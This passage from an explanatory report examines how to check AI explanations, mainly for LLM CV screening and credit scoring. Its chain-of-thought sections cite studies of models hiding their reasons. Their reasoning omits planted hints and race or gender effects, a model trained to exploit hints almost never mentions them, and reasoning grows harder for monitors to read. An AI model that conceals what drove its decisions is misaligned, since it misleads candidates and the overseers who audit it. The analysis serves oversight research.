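| Changing the input | Many runs of the model | Which changes alter the output |
| Tracing internal features | The model's weights (its learned parameters) | Whether a concept inside the model affects outputs |

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Suppose that when the assistant reached a candidate's score, "62" had a probability of 30%, "65" had 25% and "58" had 20%. A recruiter who saw this would give little weight to a one-point gap between two candidates.

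Probabilities are harder to interpret for whole sentences. If each of 20 tokens had a probability of 95%, the exact sentence had a probability of only 36% (0.95 to the power of 20). This is not the probability that the sentence is true, because other wordings with the same meaning account for part of the remaining 64%. A high probability doesn't prove that a sentence is true either, since the model might give "no evidence of SQL" a probability near 100% if the parser lost the PostgreSQL line.

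To avoid the problem of wording, the provider can run the model repeatedly and compare what the answers mean. Roy and colleagues ran each CV 20 times, because the answers could differ even with the model's randomness setting at zero. If 9 runs found SQL on a CV and 11 did not, the recruiter would know to check the CV. Even if all 20 runs agreed, the answer could still be wrong.

A model asked how confident it is simply generates more text, and a written "90% sure" needs the same calibration test as any other score. The same score can also mean different things for different models. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated the CVs that model shortlisted from those it rejected. This cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The invented candidate's score of 62 would therefore suggest shortlisting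 by the first two models and rejection by the other two. A provider that switches models without changing its threshold could change who gets an interview.

These cutoffs compare a model only with its own decisions, so they do not show whether it picks good candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) used constructed CVs with a known order of merit and found that many models could not consistently select the better-qualified candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably abstain. A recruiter who receives a confident ranking therefore can't assume that the model would have reported a tie if there were one.

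### Citations to the CV

The provider can instruct the model to attach a passage from the CV to every claim. Software can then search the CV for the exact words to confirm that the passage exists. A person or a second model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, because a citation for "five years of Go" could lead to a real line that mentions three. Even a citation that supports the claim does not show that the passage affected the score.

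Citations also work much better for what a CV contains than for what it lacks. No passage could support "no evidence of SQL", so the recruiter would have to read the whole CV to find the mistake. The provider could have the software display the lines closest in meaning to each requirement the model marks as missing. These would probably include the line about PostgreSQL.

Roy and colleagues tested a format that suits this kind of checking, in which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected when the researchers added a preferred qualification to a CV. When the researchers removed the evidence for required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. Requiring a quotation for every "present" would expose many such errors, because the supporting passage is gone. The model might still quote something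 loosely related, so somebody has to read the quotations.

### Written reasoning and later explanations

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but the model may also arrive at the same answer whatever the reasoning contains. An explanation that the recruiter requests afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, because the model generates it as a new output from the CV, the score and the question.

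Researchers can't easily observe what a model computes, so they usually judge whether its written reasoning is faithful by looking for inconsistent behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, a provider could ask whether candidate A is better qualified than candidate B, and then whether B is better qualified than A. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives a different plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments is unreliable. The paper found unfaithful reasoning even when no misleading material had been added to the prompts, though models that reason at length before answering were somewhat more faithful.

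The provider may not have the reasoning text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed developers' documentation, OpenAI released only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its newest models left the reasoning out by default. A summary is also generated text, and it may omit an important part of the reasoning.

### Testing reasoning with planted hints

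The most common test of written reasoning plants a hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of those cases mention the hint's influence in the reasoning.

If the model switches its answer on 50 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those, the result is 40%. The other 150 questions do not count.

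The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed cues, such as the position of the right answer in earlier examples, without mentioning them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training taught a model to exploit hints, the rate at which it mentioned them stayed below 2%.

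Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size did not explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A provider therefore has to test the model it uses.

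The kind of hint mattered as well, and so did the method of counting:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a language-model judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search with backup judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
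| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search accepted any reasoning with wording such as "the professor said". The judge, whose results are in the other column, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently could pass the phrase search and fail the judge's test. The judge's test is more relevant to a recruiter. In recruitment, the closest counterpart to the first hint is an old score left in a candidate's file, and the reasoning acknowledged the first hint's kind of influence least often.

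These percentages do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition and the model may have changed. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because a model that does not consistently favor one of four options will sometimes choose the hinted one anyway. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

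Young also made a rough keyword count, which found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler possible explanation is that the instructions asked the models to select one answer and not to justify it. Either way, a recruiter who reads only the final answer would miss most of the influences that the reasoning mentions.

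### What the reasoning left out in hiring tests

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on hiring decisions rather than multiple-choice questions. They gave the models real CVs under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in simple tests. When the researchers added a real company's description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

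None of the models' justifications mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had training in extended reasoning, on 63 CVs where its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. A few of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance would not consistently favour the same groups. The model's reasoning also never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who read it to check for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

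These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be less biased. Roy and colleagues found no significant link between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and their four models' scores or shortlisting decisions. The weakness in the reasoning is a separate issue, for which Karvonen and Marks offer a plausible explanation. A model may need written steps to solve a difficult problem, but it can judge a CV without them and then give many respectable reasons for its decision.

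*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) supports the first half of that explanation. It compared hints that contained an answer with hints from which the model had to calculate one. Across eleven models, the reasoning remained informative when the model had to do the calculation in writing. In recruitment, a model's written steps are therefore likely more trustworthy when it adds up months of experience across six overlapping jobs than when it judges a candidate a "strong overall fit".

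Fewer tasks now require models to write out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over its contents. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to reveal less as models improve. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already reports a decline from earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

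When training has made a model's reasoning less revealing, developers may be able to partly reverse the effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It helped with all three models that had this problem. But reasoning can predict an output without giving its cause. For example, "This candidate is not suitable" predicts a rejection very well but doesn't explain it to the recruiter.

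### Changing the CV and running the model again

The provider can test the sentence about SQL without relying on the model's account of itself. It removes the PostgreSQL line and runs each version of the CV 20 times. If the average score falls from 62 to 54, the line was raising the score, and "no evidence of SQL" misdescribes how the model reached it. If the average stays at 62, the sentence may well be faithful, but the assessment is wrong because it overlooks the PostgreSQL line. The provider should also test a version that keeps this line but omits an unimportant one of similar length, in case the model gives shorter CVs lower scores.

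It can then put the line back and add the word "SQL". If the score rises to 75, the model is responding to the word more than to the skill, and the candidate has lost 13 points because of how she described her work. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested for this kind of effect in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They rewrote CVs with different wording, structure and levels of polish, and used an automatic check to exclude versions that altered the evidence. Decisions still changed with the presentation, even for models that were good at identifying stronger candidates.

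Such tests need only inputs and outputs, so they work with closed models. Punzi and colleagues list reports on removing CV attributes among the evidence a provider could collect for any model. With an open-weight model, the provider can also calculate attributions from inside the network, for instance by using gradients to score each token. As with heat maps for images, a high score on "PostgreSQL" shows that the word mattered, but not whether the model used it as evidence of SQL.

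Testing a language model on many altered CVs can reveal rules that nobody wrote down. Roy and colleagues added and removed qualifications in CVs for 14 jobs and fitted a statistical model to the scores. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and language model, some required qualifications affected the score more than others. A recruiter who had listed four requirements as equally mandatory would not learn this from the reasons shown beside any single candidate.

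The tests also showed that the order of the CVs affected the result. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates significantly more often when her CV came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose her less than half the time when her CV came first. A true explanation of why a candidate lost may therefore include the fact that her CV came first. The provider can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders and reporting a tie when the results disagree.

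Changing the surname on a single CV gives weak evidence of discrimination. GPT-OSS-120B gave a mid-level IT candidate 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy when the CV was complete. With two required qualifications missing, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. Roy and colleagues picked out this pair after finding no overall pattern, and a few large gaps can arise by chance among so many comparisons.

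### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that correspond to concepts such as a programming language or a person's gender. They then alter a feature to see whether the output changes, because finding the feature shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it.

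Karvonen and Marks used this approach to remove the bias that the written reasoning had not revealed. They took a set of invented texts about people of different races and genders and calculated the average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u. They then adjusted the activations v for every token in every layer:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

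Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 2 and 6, b is 4. A CV at 5.5 is moved to 4, and so is every other CV. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

In the four open-weight models tested, this reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also worked when the only sign of race in the CV was membership of a college's alumni group, which deleting the candidate's name would not have hidden.

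The result is good evidence that information about race and gender inside the models affected their decisions. It does not explain why one engineer scored 62, although a provider could run her CV with and without the adjustment to see whether her score changes. The method also detects only the attributes someone chooses to test for, and Karvonen and Marks tested for two races and two genders.

Access is the bigger obstacle. The recruiter cannot do any of this, and the software provider can do it only if it has the model's weights. If the provider rents a closed model, only the model's developer can examine its internals.

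### Is imperfect reasoning still useful?

Safety researchers have argued that a model's written reasoning is worth monitoring even if it does not perfectly reflect the model's computation, as long as it often reveals problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but recommend reading models' reasoning alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

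However, a clean-looking explanation might reassure people when it shouldn't. Young warns of a "false sense of security", and the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks clearly show how it could arise.

How much a reader should be reassured by reasoning that doesn't mention a problem depends on how often it would mention the problem if there were one. Suppose an improper factor affects 100 of 1,000 assessments, and the reasoning mentions the factor only when it played a part. If the reasoning mentions it in 70% of the affected cases, close to Young's average, 30 affected assessments remain among the 930 that don't mention it. The chance that one of these was affected is about 3%, down from 10% before reading the reasoning. If the reasoning never mentions the factor, as with race and gender in the hiring tests, the chance stays at 10% however carefully the recruiter reads.

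Both positions are therefore right, but about different uses of the reasoning text. Reasoning that refers to a candidate's age or an old score in her file is a strong reason to investigate, and a provider that discards the text loses that warning. If the reasoning mentions only qualifications, that is very weak evidence that nothing else counted. Deliberate interference makes this evidence even weaker. In tests by Roy and colleagues, whenever an unauthorised instruction reversed a decision, the stated justification contained a new fault.

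The recruiter can still treat "No evidence of SQL" as a claim about the CV and check it, and she can find the PostgreSQL line in a minute. But she should not give it in a rejection letter as the reason for the score unless the provider has tested whether SQL affected the score.

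## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The provider of the CV software could test the sentence about SQL by changing the CV and running the model again. Researchers have developed several such tests, mostly for the attributions and heat maps that accompany scores. Each test has a weakness, so a provider that reports a good result should also name the test.

### Faithfulness, stability and simplicity

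In the scheme that Sovrano and colleagues use, faithfulness has three parts. An explanation should name only inputs that influenced the output, miss none that did, and cover the model's whole reasoning. Suppose the lender's software could show the officer any of these four explanations of why her applicant's risk is 40% and not 5%:

| Explanation | Names only facts the model used | Names all of them | Covers all 35 points |
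|---|---|---|---|
| Short time at current address | No | No | No |
| Missed payment | Yes | No | No |
| High debt 5, missed payment 10 | Yes | Yes | No, only 15 |
| High debt 5, missed payment 10, both together 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stability means that similar cases, or repeated runs on one case, receive similar explanations. Simplicity means that an explanation is short, for instance because it names few inputs. The only fully faithful explanation in the table is also the longest. An explanation can be both stable and simple and still be false. If the software showed "short time at current address" to every refused applicant, the explanation would be brief and consistent but false, because the lender's model does not use addresses.

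*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a simpler method, feature ablation, on 32 datasets, grouping the results by how accurate the models were. On cases that every model got right, LIME's explanations changed by 0.12 to 0.45 on average when the researchers altered a case slightly, and SHAP's by 0.99 to 1.40. LIME was therefore more stable, but it was less faithful. On a faithfulness scale from −1 to 1, LIME averaged between −0.08 and 0.28, and SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57.

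Sovrano and colleagues, by contrast, rate LIME among the least stable methods, so the settings probably matter as much as the method. The benchmark's version of LIME also shrinks its numbers towards zero, which may limit how much they can change.

### Removing the inputs that an explanation names

The most common test of faithfulness checks whether the model's output depends on the inputs that the explanation ranks highest:

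1. The tester replaces the highest-ranked inputs with neutral values.
2. The tester runs the model again and records how far the score falls.
3. A larger fall counts as better.

For the lender's applicant, removing the missed payment lowers the risk from 40% to 10%. Changing the time at the current address leaves it at 40%, which shows that the explanation citing it is false. But an explanation that names only the missed payment passes this test, even though it omits the debt. A second version of the test detects the omission by keeping only the named inputs and neutralising everything else. With only the missed payment, the risk is 15%, so the explanation omits something that accounts for the other 25 points.

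These two versions can favour opposite explanations, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove. An example in their paper helps to show why. A credit model adds 3 to an applicant's score for late payments and 2.5 for recent credit enquiries, where a higher score means more risk. It adds another 4 only if the applicant has both a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that they use most of their available credit. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5, and the lender may name two reasons:

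| Reasons named | Score after removing them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and enquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and high utilisation | 2.5 | 3 |

The removal test favours the second pair, because the score falls further. The keep-only test favours the first, because more of the score remains.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such tests depends on what the explanation is for. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and utilisation, so the top two reasons listed would be late payments and enquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. The second pair is therefore more useful for finding errors.

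Removal also has a technical flaw, because the tester has to replace the removed value with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on which replacement is chosen. The replacement may also create a case unlike any the model has seen, such as a person with no credit history and twelve years of repayments. If the score then falls, the strange combination may be the cause, rather than the importance of the input. Retraining the model without the input avoids this problem, but it tests a new model instead of the one the lender uses.

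The test also favors methods that resemble it. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time with its average and records the change in the output, which is nearly what the faithfulness metric does. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, feature ablation's average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, far above those of SHAP and LIME. They attribute this partly to the similarity between the method and the metric.

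### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when a tester destroys what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test for heat maps. The tester replaces a network's weights with random numbers, in all layers or one layer at a time, and compares the new heat map with the original. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient explanation is the two weights, so the explanation changes whenever they do.

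According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the network's weights, although both had done well on other metrics. The review also describes a companion test that trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks whether the maps differ.

However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, networks learned to label only one of several objects combined in an image. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, so its original failure may have had as much to do with the images as with the method.

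Passing the test doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly either. If software displayed the two weights in the wrong order, as (w₂, w₁), its explanation would change with the model and still be wrong about both inputs. The test can still reveal a method that ignores the model.

### Planting a known rule

Testers can also set up cases where they already know the right explanation. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this with clinical notes. The model's instructions are to classify a note as urgent if it contains a certain code word, whatever the symptoms. The explanation software then masks words in the note to find which ones affected the classification, and it should pick out the code word.

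In some of the 300 cases, the note contains a lookalike, such as "velvetwood" when the code word is "velvet", which a faithful explanation should ignore. Some rules require two code words together, so the explanation should name both. Other rules require only one of two words, which is difficult for any method that masks words one at a time. If the note contains both, masking either one does not change the output, and the method may rate both as unimportant.

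In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a network on tabular data to follow a formula with three inputs, then changed the inputs to measure how much each one influenced the network. They compared explanations with the network's behaviour rather than the formula, because a network may learn something other than what its designers intended. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, simple gradients scored 0.98, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. On images of birds, no method scored above 0.38.

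A low score here does not always mean that an explanation is wrong. The "true" importance of an input depends on how it is defined, and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many orders of changing the inputs, measures something different from a test that changes one input at a time. A formula with three inputs is also much simpler than a real credit model. Still, *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without a known answer, metrics usually give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another.

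### Repeating the explanation

To test stability, the provider can explain the same case several times with different random seeds, or change the case very slightly and explain it again. The two SHAP runs by Hwang and colleagues failed the simplest form of this test because they listed different top reasons for the same refused loan.

Averages can hide rare failures. In one group of cases in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, small alterations changed feature ablation's explanations by 0.27 on average, but by 72.6 at most. A provider should therefore report the worst result as well as the average.

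The provider can also retrain the model and check whether the explanations stay the same. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings of variables across models of credit-card defaults in Taiwan. The most and least predictive variables kept similar ranks, while those in the middle often changed rank. If a lender gives four reasons for a refusal, the first is therefore likely to be more dependable than the fourth.

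A method that gives every applicant the same explanation, such as "short time at current address", passes every test of stability. Some changes in explanations are also correct. For example, SHAP gives high debt fewer points if the applicant has never missed a payment, because debt then matters less to the lender's model.

A faithful explanation of a credit model could easily show income raising the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowering it for the rest, because a low income should raise the risk and a high one should lower it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, treat such a split as a sign of instability. They explained a credit model with 17 inputs and found that income's most common direction of effect applied to only 53% of applicants.

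The more worrying result came when they gave the attributions to a small language model to write reasons for the loan officer. In the case they checked, it described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. A provider that presents explanations in prose has to test the prose as well as the numbers behind it.

### The disagreement problem

Two methods can explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at US companies, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

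The researchers turned these answers into measurements. Suppose one method lists debt, missed payments and income as its top three inputs, and another lists missed payments, debt and age. The lists share two of three inputs, so their "feature agreement" is 0.67. No input has the same position in both, so their "rank agreement" is 0.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 facts per applicant. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, but the pixel rankings of two gradient methods were almost unrelated.

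In another study, 25 participants from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they judged that SHAP's explanation disagreed with another, they relied on SHAP's about two-thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because someone who picks the most plausible explanation may never notice that the model relies on something implausible. Of the 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work, only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

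More recent results are similar. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but two random lists of ten out of 17 would share about six. The rank correlation was 0.43, meaning the methods put roughly seven in ten pairs of inputs in the same order. On the German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed even about whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

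*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Checking for agreement is a reasonable way to decide which cases to examine first, but it can't establish which explanation is right. Two different explanations can both be correct, as with the lender's SHAP points before and after the reference case changed. Two methods can also agree but mislead because both fill in missing values in the same unrealistic way.

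### Whether the tests agree

The tests agree only partly with one another, which limits how far a provider can use them to choose between conflicting explanations. *DocXEval* (2026), which examined models that read documents, found that five faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods very similarly, while two others showed no correlation with the rest. Several of the five work by removing inputs, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared procedure.

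In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested the metrics themselves. They deliberately damaged explanations of models for 13 datasets, by adding noise or by shuffling the effects so that a high income might get the effect of a low one. A sound metric should rate the undamaged version as better, and guessing would do so half the time.

| Metric | Correct when the damage was moderate noise | Correct when the damage was shuffling |
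|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Largest change after small alterations (stability) | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness (simplicity) | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity (simplicity) | 33.3% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation removes groups of inputs and checks whether the score falls most when their attributions are largest. Infidelity alters the inputs slightly and compares the actual change in the score with the change the attributions predict. Infidelity did well in the noise test but usually rated the shuffled explanation above the original, probably because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects intact. The two simplicity metrics usually rated the damaged version higher in both tests, since noise tends to exaggerate the attributions of a few inputs, which makes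 an explanation look more focused.

Selbæk and Hammer devised the second metric in the table, which adds up the effects an explanation assigns to each input and checks how well the total reproduces the model's predictions for new cases. They acknowledge that their way of damaging explanations may give this metric an advantage, and that an explanation cannot score higher on it for describing combinations of inputs, such as the lender's extra 20 points.

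The faithfulness of an explanation also depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME had a 6% rate of faithfulness violations for models of Californian house prices, but 20% to 26% for models of wine quality, which use eleven correlated chemical measurements. Credit files also contain many related facts, so a provider cannot assume that a good result on a public dataset will carry over to its own data.

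Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) adds that whoever reports conflicting results should state which property takes priority and why. For a loan officer, faithfulness should come first, because a short and consistent account of the wrong reasons would lead her to check the wrong facts.

### What an auditor can check

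A provider that wants to avoid challenges could engineer explanations that reassure readers without reflecting what its model does. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such explanations may be impossible to contest, because no single correct explanation exists with which to compare them. An auditor who sees only the explanations can't rule this out, however many of them there are. What the auditor can check depends on access:

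| The auditor has | The auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Explanations only | Whether the numbers add up and similar applicants get similar reasons |
| Applicants' files as well | Whether the facts in the explanations match the files |
| The ability to run the model on chosen cases | Whether the score changes when the named facts change, and whether unnamed facts also change it |
| The model's weights and the explanation software | Whether the explanations change with the weights, and whether the software recovers a planted rule |

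The third level matters most. With it, an auditor of the invented lender could change an applicant's address and see that the risk stays at 40%. The auditor should choose the cases, because a provider could pick favorable ones. The auditor also needs records showing that the model under test is the version that made the decisions, and that the explanations under test came from the same software and settings as the explanations the officers saw.

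### What a good score supports

If an explanation passes several of these tests, the lender can make a claim about its model, such as "this applicant's score depends on the high debt and the missed payment". The claim is strongest if the lender tested this applicant's explanation, because an average over many cases can hide individual failures. Even a correct explanation may reveal nothing about how the model treats anyone else, as the theorems by Günther and colleagues show.

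A good result on these tests is no evidence that the model's output is right. The explanation based on another customer's late instalment, for example, would pass every test. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, SHAP's average faithfulness was 0.21 to 0.53 on cases that all the models got wrong, not far below the 0.28 to 0.57 on cases they all got right. An officer who assumed that a faithful explanation meant a correct score would be misled in many of the cases the models got wrong.

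The tests also do not measure whether anyone understands the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could spread its information across forty inputs, score well on their metric and still be useless to a practitioner. Researchers have to test explanations with people to find out whether the loan officer makes better decisions with one than without one.

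## Whether explanations help people judge outputs

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping a loan officer tell a good score from a bad one. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a series of cases with AI advice, add explanations for some participants, and compare the groups. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

### Feeling informed and deciding well

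Studies of explanations measure at least four things: whether people feel informed, whether they can predict what the model will do, whether their decisions become more accurate, and whether they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Explanations often improve one of these without improving the others.

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they feel informed, but their answers are a poor guide to how well they judge outputs. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people whether various texts helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. People found the model's own written reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases. They found an argument in favour of the answer helpful in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. When people found the model's reasoning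 helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those they accepted were wrong.

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee that people will use it well either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked participants to guess what price a model would predict for a New York apartment. Those who could see the formula of a model with only two inputs guessed best. But when they then estimated the actual price, they followed the model no more closely than people who had a black box with eight inputs, even though the model's estimates were better than their own.

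Accuracy is closer to what a lender cares about, but it can mislead if the AI in the experiment is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, as it acknowledges. Anyone who always followed the advice would have scored perfectly, so the experiment cannot show how explanations affect people's decisions when the AI is wrong.

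### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a lender tests an officer on 100 old loans for which it already knows who repaid. The software recommends approving or refusing each one, and 80 of its recommendations are right.

| | Officer follows | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that she follows, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that she rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. She follows 72 right outputs and rejects 8 wrong ones, so her decision is right in 80 cases, the same number as the software alone.

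Now suppose an explanation makes her five percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. She follows 76 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones, which gives her 76 + 7 = 83 correct decisions. Her accuracy has risen by three points, but she catches seven errors instead of eight. If the software is right more often than it is wrong, an explanation that simply makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

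*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People did not catch measurably fewer errors with explanations, but the paper warns against treating the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

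### Experiments up to 2024

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) re-examined these studies and found that the AI alone usually did better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that got people to agree with that AI more often would have improved their accuracy, but using the AI's answers alone would have been more accurate still.

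Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

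The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. For the reviews, explanations written by experts were not significantly better than the AI's own.

Readable models had a similar problem in the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave everyone the same predictions and varied only the number of inputs and whether people could see the formula. One test case was an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was implausibly high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra detail kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was.

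The participants were members of the public using a formula for the first time, and a loan officer who works with the same scorecard every day might do better. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a readable model makes errors easy to see. The experiments involved 3,800 people in all, and a second experiment with lower prices produced the same pattern.

In a study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They also saw AI predictions, some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

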